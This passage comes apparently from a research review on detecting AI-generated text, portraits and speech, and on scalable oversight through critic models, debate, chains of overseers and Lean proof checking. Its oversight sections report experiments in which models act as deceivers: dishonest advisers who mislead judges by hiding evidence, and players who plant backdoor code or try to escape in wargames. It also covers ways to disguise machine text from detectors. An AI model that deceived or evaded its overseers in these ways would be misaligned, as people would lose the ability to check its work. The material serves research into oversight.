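Majority voting accounts for much of the difference between the panel's near-perfect score and the results of other experiments. Individually, the five readers were right 79% to 96% of the time over the whole experiment. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would fail on about one or two articles in 300, and it failed on one. The readers relied on different cues, so three of them seldom misjudged the same article. Most other experiments report the average person's accuracy, which should not be compared with the accuracy of a vote.

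A panel is feasible for a few important decisions, but this one cost $10 per article, at $2 per reader. It did not mistake any of the 150 human articles for machine work, which is impressive, though its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

The panel also had a week to finish each batch of 60 articles, with breaks whenever they liked. Readers judged 8 to 12 articles an hour. In the news experiment by Loth and colleagues, participants improved over the first 15 to 20 texts but got worse after about 30, when they increasingly called everything fake. The researchers attribute the decline to fatigue, which might also affect someone who checks a large pile of essays in one sitting.

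That experiment is weaker evidence about identification than one might expect from 2,318 judgments. About 98% of the texts came from machines, so fewer than 50 of the judgments may have been of human writing. With such a mix, people can also become more accurate just by answering "machine" more often, which makes the early improvement hard to interpret. The paper also reports that each of 1,054 people judged at least five texts, which is inconsistent with its total because it would require more than 5,000 judgments. Loth and colleagues found that people with more "expertise" were more accurate, but they measured expertise by asking people how familiar they were with fake news, not by testing their knowledge of a subject or of machine writing.

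Length may explain some of the differences. The articles the panel read averaged roughly 600 to 800 words, several times the length of an abstract, which gave readers more chances to notice a cue. But the surgeons who read 2,500-word papers were right only 54% of the time, so a long text doesn't help much if the reader is unsure what to look for.

The kind of writing also matters. In their pilot study, Russell and colleagues also used stories from the online forum Reddit, and the four inexperienced readers caught 62.5% of the machine-written ones, slightly more than with articles. The researchers attributed much of this to superficial differences. People on Reddit used abbreviations, capital letters and crude language, which the model had not been instructed to use. A student passing off a machine's essay as their own would probably not leave such an obvious difference.

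The panel's results concern models from 2024 and should not be applied to those of 2026 without a new test. Four of the five readers adapted to o1-pro without training or feedback, which is some reason for optimism. But some of their knowledge applied only to particular models, so a reader would have to keep learning each new model's habits. One reader, who relied heavily on the words that ChatGPT overuses and had never used Claude, caught only 24 of the Claude articles and wrongly flagged 9 human ones. Even a correct list of such words can produce false accusations, because people write "delve" and "crucial" too.

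Fine-tuning is a bigger problem because it can remove the habits themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues spent a median of $81 per author to fine-tune ChatGPT and generate enough text for a novel. Most of the experiments with readers used models that worked from instructions alone, so they tested people on machine writing that someone with a modest budget could make harder to recognise.

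## Experiments that compare machine judges with human judges

Russell and colleagues' panel would have needed about 100 hours per reader, and $10,000 in total, to judge 1,000 articles. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, and $376 with Pangram, a commercial detector. At those prices, the main question is how accurate the programs are, and their accuracy has changed a great deal since 2024.

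### Two kinds of machine judge

Developers train a classifier on texts they know were written by humans or by machines, adjusting it until it gives machine texts high scores and human texts low ones. The user then picks a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as machine work.

The alternative is a general language model, the kind that runs a chatbot, with no specific training in detecting machine writing. The user pastes in a text, asks who wrote it and gets an answer, often with reasons.

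General models used to be very bad at telling machines from people in conversation. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 transcripts of 500 conversations from an earlier live test, half of which had a human answering the questions. GPT-4 judged 36% correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 31% correctly, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Students who read the same transcripts were right 49% of the time, and the people who had asked the questions were right 65% of the time. Both models were more likely to call GPT-4 human than to call a real person human.

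By 2025, trained classifiers were already much better than people at recognising machine writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source program on 1,992 passages, including news, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. The machine passages came from four language models of that year. Both researchers work at the University of Chicago and declared no conflicts of interest.

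Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution should first set a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate it will accept, then adjust each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and see how much machine text the detector still catches. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without missing much machine text. On medium and long passages it made almost no errors of either kind. GPTZero and Originality.ai, the other two commercial detectors, did fairly well but were unreliable on passages of fewer than 50 words. Jabarian and Imas considered the open-source program, RoBERTa, unsuitable where the stakes are high.

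Pangram's result is also evidence that machine and human texts in these genres still differed greatly in 2025, because a detector can make almost no errors only if the total variation distance (TV) between them is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues expected this distance to shrink as models improved, and perhaps it has, but not enough to prevent nearly perfect detection.

### General models catch up with trained detectors

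Desai and colleagues tested 72 language models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model got one document at a time, without internet access or examples, and judged separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. "Ideas" meant what the text claims or narrates and how it is organised. The documents came from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. Ten models judged the whole collection, and all 72 judged a sample of 860 documents.

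On the whole collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. That difference is too small to rank them.

In the smaller sample, the researchers also counted how often a model was right about both the prose and the ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about both 27% of the time, just above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, reached 91%. Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, accuracy correlated with that score at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

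Such a strong correlation suggests that people who build more capable models get better detectors without trying to, but general ability may not be the cause. The more capable models are also mostly newer, and newer models were trained on more machine writing. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI produced 31% of the good-quality web text collected in August 2026.

The table shows how often several judges were right about who wrote the prose in the sample of 860.

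| | Person's ideas and prose | AI's ideas, person's prose | AI's ideas and prose | Person's ideas, AI-written or AI-polished prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 96% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 100% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 56% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96% | 96.5% | not scored |
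| ProseLens (a trained detector) | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 48.2% |

All the judges in the last column did worst on human text that a model had rewritten or polished, and even the best missed nearly one in five of these texts. This is partly because the datasets count any text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, and in the lightest edits the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only after more extensive editing, so the researchers did not score it here. A teacher who allows spelling corrections would probably prefer Pangram's definition.

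The models differed much more on texts that people had written from an AI's ideas, as a student might after asking a chatbot for an outline. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the origin of the ideas in 98% of these texts, and Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, did so in only 30%. The sample appears to contain 50 such texts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A model may have seen public test documents during training and could then score well from memory. Desai and colleagues therefore tried 200 stories published or generated after the judges' training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, in case the models were reasoning that a text from 2015 must be human. For three leading models, this changed at most four of the 190 verdicts on prose or on ideas, no more than asking the same question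 twice did.

A further check, using 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released, is harder to interpret. The leading models matched Pangram's verdicts on 93% to 98% of the articles, but nobody had independent proof of who wrote them, so a model and Pangram could both be wrong about the same article. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram classified as human. Some of these may have been machine work, but if all were mistakes, the false-positive rate on new text would be about 50 times the rate on the older collection. If machines wrote 1% of texts, about 99% of those Carbon flagged would be machine-written at the older rate, but only about 66% at the newer one.

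Bradley Emi, one of the paper's authors, works for Pangram Labs, which gave the project credits for its detector. The finding that general models match Pangram does little to promote the company's product, but the news check uses Pangram's verdicts as the standard. The main experiments had no human judges of who wrote a text, so they compare machine judges only with one another.

### Conversations and short answers

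*Inverse Turing Bench* compares machine and human judges on conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests. The researchers gave machine judges 557 pairs of transcripts, each pair with one human witness and one machine witness, and asked which was which. GPTZero was right 89% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78% and GPT-5.5 76%. The original interrogators were right only 55% of the time, although they had chosen the questions. Judging from a finished transcript may be easier than judging while thinking up the next question, and the benchmark has no results for people who only read the transcripts.

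Many machine judges were no better than the interrogators. GPT-4 was right 48% of the time and GPT-3.5 40%. DetectGPT, an open-source program that measures how much less probable a passage becomes when its wording changes slightly, was right 46% of the time. More reasoning before the answer didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time with no reasoning and 58% with the most.

The persona prompt that had misled people also misled the general models. Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of pairs when the machine had no persona and 59% when it had one. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93% to 58%, and the interrogators' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona, presumably because slang and a shy manner had little effect on the statistical patterns it had learned.

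GPTZero did poorly against ELIZA, the old rule-based chatbot. It picked the human in only 59% of those pairs, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 picked the human every time. *Inverse Turing Bench* describes GPTZero as a program that works from word probabilities, whereas Desai and colleagues class it with the trained classifiers. Either way, it detects patterns typical of modern language models, which ELIZA's replies lack. ELIZA's replies made so little sense that they presumably looked mechanical to the general models.

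These scores come from choosing between two conversations. When GPTZero classified the witness's side of a single conversation, its accuracy was 77%, which is closer to what someone could expect when checking whether one correspondent is a machine.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) give more detail on how people and machines go wrong. They used short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each followed by a question about what a character meant. A judge saw one answer by a person and one by a model, and had to pick out either the machine's answer or the person's. The researchers kept only correct answers, so judges couldn't tell who or what wrote an answer by checking whether it was right. Each of the 3,824 human participants judged one pair, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged the same pairs.

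The table gives each group's sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing. A judge who never made a mistake would score about 2.6, given the number of judgements per pair and the correction the researchers applied.

| | Looking for the machine's answer | Looking for the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4's answers | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 judging GPT-4's answers | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People judging GPT-5's answers | 0.77 | 0.27 |
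| GPT-5 judging GPT-5's answers | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4's negative score means it usually chose the machine's answer when asked to find the person's. It tended to pick the longer answer whatever the task, and GPT-4's answers were longer than people's. GPT-5 was a far better judge, even though people found its answers harder to recognise.

Zhao and colleagues then measured how much evidence of their origin the answers contained. A simple statistical model, using 12 features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's 98% of the time and GPT-5's 92.5% of the time. So GPT-5 wrote more like a person, but most of the evidence remained and the human judges failed to use it. They still treated length as a cue, which had worked for GPT-4 but did not work for GPT-5. People who often used chatbots relied more on punctuation and typing errors, and they identified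 the machine's answer more accurately.

GPT-5's explanations of its judgements were less accurate than people's explanations of theirs. It cited greater detail and readability as signs of machine work, but was more likely to attribute work with those qualities to people. If a judge like this were used to accuse a student, it could give plausible reasons that had little to do with its verdict.

### Pictures and speech

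The oldest large comparison, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), included 25,650 tests in which judges saw a single human or machine response. The tasks included captioning pictures, associating words, holding conversations, naming objects and estimating colours. In the three language tasks, human judges' average accuracy was between 53% and 57%. The researchers report that simple machine-learning programs trained on such responses did much better than people. The systems that produced the responses are long out of date, but the study showed early on that a machine judge can find cues that people overlook without understanding much.

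General models overtook people at detecting AI-generated portraits only in the summer of 2026. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models the photographs and AI-made portraits that 1,667 participants in a Korean study had already judged.

The participants, adults aged 20 to 69, had taken part in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, who work in South Korea. The participants were right 85% of the time on average, but accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties.

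Each model was given the same four labelled practice pictures as the participants and then judged 198 portraits one at a time. Of the 14 models available in June 2026, the best scored 87%, about the same as young adults. Five more models appeared within about four weeks. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 93%, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 92% over five further runs with different practice pictures.

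The error rates behind the average differ widely. The table shows the share of accusations that would be right, according to the formula, if AI made one portrait in ten.

| Judge | AI portraits caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 14% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 1.5% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% | 33% |
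| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 68% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 1.5% | 57% |

In the run shown here, Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait, but its "AI" verdicts were less reliable than an ordinary adult's. GPT-5.6 Sol identified fewer AI portraits but mislabelled only one of the 66 real photographs as AI. People of every age showed little bias towards answering "real" or "AI", while most models clearly favoured one answer.

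The models were also unstable. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with different practice pictures, about a quarter of a typical model's answers changed at least once over six runs. Some of those changes were random and would have occurred even with identical instructions.

People judged speech more accurately than general models did. In *Human or Machine?*, 397 listeners judged short recorded dialogues and were right 73% of the time. Nine general models that accept audio averaged 45%, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

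The mix of recordings explains most of the gap between the models' 45% average and the 50% expected from guessing. Two-thirds of the test dialogues had machine voices, and most of the models tended to answer "human". GPT-4o's audio version recognised 96% of the human dialogues but almost none of those made with text-to-speech programs. If human and machine dialogues count equally, the nine models average 49%, which is about chance. A judge who always answered "machine" would have been correct for 67% of the dialogues, a higher score than any of the nine models achieved.

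The researchers then built a judge from Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the nine models. People had rated dialogues on 18 qualities, such as rhythm, breathing sounds, emotion and excessive politeness. The researchers trained the model to predict those ratings and fitted a simple classifier that combined the ratings into a verdict. This raised accuracy from 42% to 96%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had raised it only to 57%.

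Many of the human dialogues came from existing collections, while the team recorded the human–machine ones in a studio, so a judge might learn to tell them apart partly by how they were recorded. This is less likely to be the whole explanation for the new judge's accuracy because it also scored 97% on three outside sets, including noisy telephone calls.

### Why machines win in some media and lose in others

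A machine judge can succeed only if the output contains evidence of its maker and the judge receives that evidence and interprets it correctly. Text meets all three conditions when the judge is a language model. The model receives every comma and typing error, whereas a person reads for meaning and barely notices them. The model has also processed far more machine writing than any teacher has read.

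A model can often identify an anonymous writer whose work is familiar to it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 conference, though nobody had published the reviews or their authorship. Desai and colleagues found that it correctly named the writers of 69% of Reddit comments by users with more than 500 recent posts in the same part of the forum, and 2% for users with none. A model seems to recognise a frequent writer much as an acquaintance would, and the writing of a well-known AI company's models is more familiar to it than almost anyone's.

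The audible differences between people and machines were mostly in delivery. The speech systems came close to people in coherence and memory, but their rhythm was stiff and their emotion weak. Everyone has years of practice at hearing rhythm and emotion in other people's speech. The general models had probably learned mainly to work out what a speaker means, and a missing breath doesn't matter for that. Qwen2.5-Omni's improvement suggests that the recordings contained plenty of evidence and that the model could be trained to use it, but the training depended on human listeners' ratings of rhythm and emotion.

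Some machine judges lose because their threshold is poor, even when they can distinguish human from machine work well. Claude Fable 5 separated real from AI portraits better than any other judge in that experiment, but it labelled portraits "AI" too readily, which erased most of its advantage. Users can adjust the threshold of a trained classifier, but not that of a general model that returns a one-word answer. Asking the general model for a probability may help if its probabilities are informative.

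The finding that machine judges did worse than humans on speech may already be out of date, because the nine models date from 2025 or earlier. On portraits, machine judges went from matching young adults to outperforming them within four weeks.

The human judges in these comparisons were also ordinary volunteers, not people selected for skill as in the study by Russell and colleagues. The experiments therefore show that machines have surpassed the typical person at identifying some kinds of machine work. Testing whether machines also surpass a practised reader, or a panel of practised readers, would require giving the machines and the readers the same texts.

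### Whether a judge keeps up with newer models

The best machine judges are often newer than the machines they judge. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 came out after the models in Jones and Bergen's conversations, and the AI portraits were a year old when the winning models judged them. The judges' training data may therefore have included work by the machines they were judging. In a school or at a magazine, the judge is usually older than the model, since students and authors can use a model on the day it appears.

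In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the age of the judge separately from the age of the writer. They had 15 language models each write 1,000 short texts, then judge all the models' texts and 1,000 human ones. The table shows the false-positive rate and the average accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts.

| Judges | Texts by models of 2023 to early 2024 | Texts by models of 2024–25 | Texts by models of 2026 | Human texts wrongly flagged |
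|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of 2023 to early 2024 | 51.5% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 13.0% |
| Models of 2024–25 | 61.8% | 61.9% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Models of 2026 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 91.5% | 3.6% |

Newer texts were harder for judges from 2024 onwards, but the age of the judge affected accuracy much more. The 2026 models missed 13% of the texts by their own generation, compared with 6% or 7% of older texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, with an average accuracy of 99%. The human texts came from a public collection, so some of the newer judges may have been trained on them.

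Yuan and colleagues tested 15 models and found that they were not generally better at recognising their own texts than those of other models from the same generation. Four were significantly better, three were significantly worse, and the other eight showed no clear difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about five percentage points less accurate on its own writing. GPT-5's success with its own answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment therefore probably reflects general skill more than self-recognition.

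A judge can sometimes recognise the work of a model released after it. Desai and colleagues asked several models which company's AI had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and was as accurate on texts by two models released after it. A company's models seem to keep some habits from one version to the next. For example, according to the judges' explanations, GPT models hedge their claims and Gemini models invent named sources in news articles.

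Claude Fable 5.2 identified the exact version for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead. For texts from eight less prominent AI companies, it named the right company only 35% of the time. For example, it attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. This may be because Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output, a practice Anthropic has accused the company of.

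Someone who only wants to know whether a machine wrote a text doesn't need the judge to identify the right company. A new model with an unfamiliar style could be a bigger problem, as ELIZA was for GPTZero, and the developers of a trained classifier would then have to collect examples and retrain it. Deliberate disguise can also lower detection rates, by an amount that depends on the disguise and the detector. Users can test a judge on fresh machine texts whenever a new model appears, but fresh human texts are harder to obtain because users can no longer be sure that a person wrote a recent article or essay.

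## Experiments on checking answers with machine help

A program that recognises machine writing cannot determine whether a summary leaves out something important or whether a proof contains a mistake. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising machines whose work people find hard to assess. They have tested several kinds of help, including a model that criticises an answer and a pair of models that argue for opposite answers before a judge. In mathematics, a program can also check each step of a formal proof.

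To test whether help works, researchers need questions whose answers they know and judges who struggle to answer them without help. Some researchers choose questions that exceed the judge's knowledge or skill, which creates a real ability gap. Others let the helper see something the judge can't, such as the story the questions are about. Hiding a text is convenient, but it mainly tests whether the helper can pass on information. A judge facing a machine that surpasses people may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

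### A model that criticises an answer

In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives a question and an answer, and a model lists possible faults in the answer. The judge checks each criticism and keeps the valid ones. This should help whenever confirming a fault is easier than finding it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested at OpenAI whether a model's criticisms help people find faults in summaries. Paid workers read a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, then wrote down every fault they could find. Some of them also saw up to eight criticisms by a model. Other workers had written some of the summaries to be misleading, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice, so the researchers knew what the flaw was. Workers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% without them. In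 summaries written by the model itself, they found something to criticise 78% of the time with help and 54% without.

The researchers hid nothing from the participants, and the model's criticisms were helpful less often than human ones. The model still helped because people overlook things in a long passage, especially when told, as these participants were, to read only as much as they need.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to computer code, using a stronger model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded the changes. Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language, then reviewed the code, typically for about 50 minutes. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise, caught far more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On code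 containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors who didn't know who had written each review preferred the machine's review to the human's 63% of the time.

This gap partly reflected a real difference in ability, because the contractors sometimes didn't know a particular software library. But McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's list of problems wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They also reported more bugs that didn't exist, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. Models that listed more problems likewise caught more real bugs but reported more false ones. Someone using such a critic therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real bug found, as a teacher does with a detector of AI text.

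Both experiments used models that are now out of date. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) takes the same approach but uses AI judges instead of people. The judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and a critic's argument, so the researchers do not create the gap between judge and model by hiding a text.

### Two models that debate

A critic can be wrong, and a judge who cannot assess the answer may not be able to assess the criticism either. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed giving the critic an opponent. Two equally capable models receive opposite answers to a question. Over several rounds, each defends its own answer and attacks the other's, and then a less capable judge decides which is right. The proposal depends on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

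Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can ask the model questions. They typically have the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't use its confidence to work out whether the answer is right.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters had the full text and could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

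| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who have read the story answer at least 89% of such questions correctly, so debate made the human judges nearly as accurate as readers. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate with debate but less accurate with a single adviser.

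But the researchers had created the whole gap by hiding the story, which the judges could presumably have understood. The judges also depended on the marked quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could have made up a different plot. Many difficult questions have no text that a debater could quote to settle them.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much of the benefit remains when judges can see everything. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four language models as judges. On the three sets that came with an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article worked better.

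Debate gave little benefit on five sets of text questions, including mathematics, logic and science, where nothing was hidden from the judge. As a judge, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference. The weakest judge did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. To benefit from debate, a judge may need to be weaker than the debaters but still able to follow their arguments.

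### Human judges with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues used no human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and withheld no information from them. The questions were about scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Each participant chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general subject.

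| Kind of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate alone, and with so few, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. These people also began well below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had merely confused them into guessing. The people with one adviser started at 51.3%, so confusion could not have improved their score in the same way.

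Voting gives better evidence that debate helps, because by a rough calculation 65.3% is clearly above chance. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not make groups more accurate. Of all the people who judged a debate, including those who went on to discuss it, 61.3% were right, but this rose to 75% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% were that confident, so relying on them would leave most questions undecided.

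The gap was real, but it was mostly a gap in knowledge. The participants could probably have answered many of the questions after an hour with a good encyclopaedia. The experiment does not show how people would judge a debate about something they couldn't understand even with the relevant books open.

Without help, the AI judges GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right 84.9% and 85.3% of the time, far more often than people were with help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance.

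*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a smaller difference in the same direction. People who followed a debate judged factual claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models told to judge as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs would.

Earlier evidence was more favourable to assisted judges. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable assistant while answering difficult questions. The participants did much better than they had alone, and better than the assistant alone. People could improve on a 2022 model's answers, but that is no reason to expect them to improve on a current model's answers in the same subjects.

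### How success changes as the gap grows

An experiment with one judge and one debater says little about what will happen when the next model is stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had many language models play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the deceiver's rating in a game is *H* and the overseer's is *G*, the overseer's chance of winning is

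*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, a deficit of 200 points gives 24%, and a deficit of 400 gives 9%. The models' general ability has a separate rating, taken from a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. A 400-point gap on that site means people would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven.

Engels and colleagues propose that as general ability increases, skill at a particular game stays flat at first, then rises, then levels off. Players are hopeless until they reach some level of ability, and eventually more ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. A stronger machine therefore has no advantage over a weaker overseer at any task the overseer has completely mastered.

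The researchers also estimated whether a chain of overseers, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one, could bridge a large gap. Every link has to succeed, so if three links each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 73% of the time. The table gives their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, assuming the best number of links.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
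|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate seems far ahead largely because a judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the judge's estimated success rate in debate is barely better than chance.

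The results behind the estimate are more encouraging. The main debate experiment used questions about common misconceptions and hid nothing from the judge. More capable judges were more accurate, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the coding game, more capable deceivers won more often, but mainly because their malicious functions were more likely to work. Working malicious functions from more capable models were no harder to notice than those from less capable ones.

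All of the players were language models, so these estimates do not apply directly to people. Still, a human judge's ability stays roughly fixed while the models improve, so the gap between them will keep growing unless the help improves too.

### Relying on a confident assistant

Help can also make a judge less accurate. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, was right 84.4% of the time before questioning one adviser but 76.6% of the time afterwards. The adviser argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions and persuaded the judge to abandon some correct answers.

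People can be misled too. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges with one adviser were right 78% of the time. They did worse with dishonest advisers than with honest ones, so dishonest advisers misled them more than 22% of the time, and at most 44%, which would be the figure if they had made no mistakes with honest advisers. Judges usually went wrong because they failed to get the adviser to produce the passages that would have exposed it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier study by Michael and colleagues in which many errors occurred for a similar reason, because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

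Saunders and colleagues measured whether people accept bad criticisms. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when workers had help and 73% when they had none, so help hardly affected the proportion. But workers with help made more criticisms, so by a simple calculation the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Outside the laboratory, a good assistant is right most of the time, which makes its errors harder to catch. A judge who always agrees with an assistant that is 84% accurate will be right 84% of the time without detecting a single error. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people who knew that the system was usually but not always right. It concludes that it isn't easy to give such judges useful help.

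Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The AI judges were about as easily convinced when it chose a wrong answer as when it chose a right one. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judges rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also some more of its right ones.

| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 840 | 798 | 714 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 160 | 128 | 72 |
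| Judge's accuracy | 83.0% | 80.2% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 13.8% | 9.2% |

The judge with one adviser is more accurate but lets through many more errors. People might reasonably prefer that judge when choosing a restaurant, but not when checking drug doses.

A judge can rely less on trust by asking for evidence that is easy to test, such as a calculation to repeat or a reference to look up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses such exchanges using two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the judge carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time, and three independent checks at most 6.4% of the time. But the checks are not independent if the judge has misunderstood the question, because the same misunderstanding can cause errors in all three.

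### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs. The author states the theorem in Lean, then gives a proof in which every step follows from an axiom, a definition or something already proved. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails.

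If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from the stated axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. For this one kind of correctness, it doesn't matter how much more able the author is than the judge. The author could be a machine that surpasses every mathematician, and the proof could be a million lines long and impossible for any person to follow.

Lean cannot check whether a theorem states what its author meant. It would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. A more complicated theorem can have the same problem if its author mistakenly imposes conditions that nothing satisfies. Lean's conventions can also mislead readers. In its natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0 because there are no negative numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a reader expects.

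A person therefore still has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, and check that the proof adds no assumptions. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires understanding the subject. A mathematician who could never have proved the theorem may well be able to tell whether the statement in Lean expresses it correctly.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased language model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI selected the results it considered significant enough to publish, so the collection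 does not show how often the model's proofs are correct.

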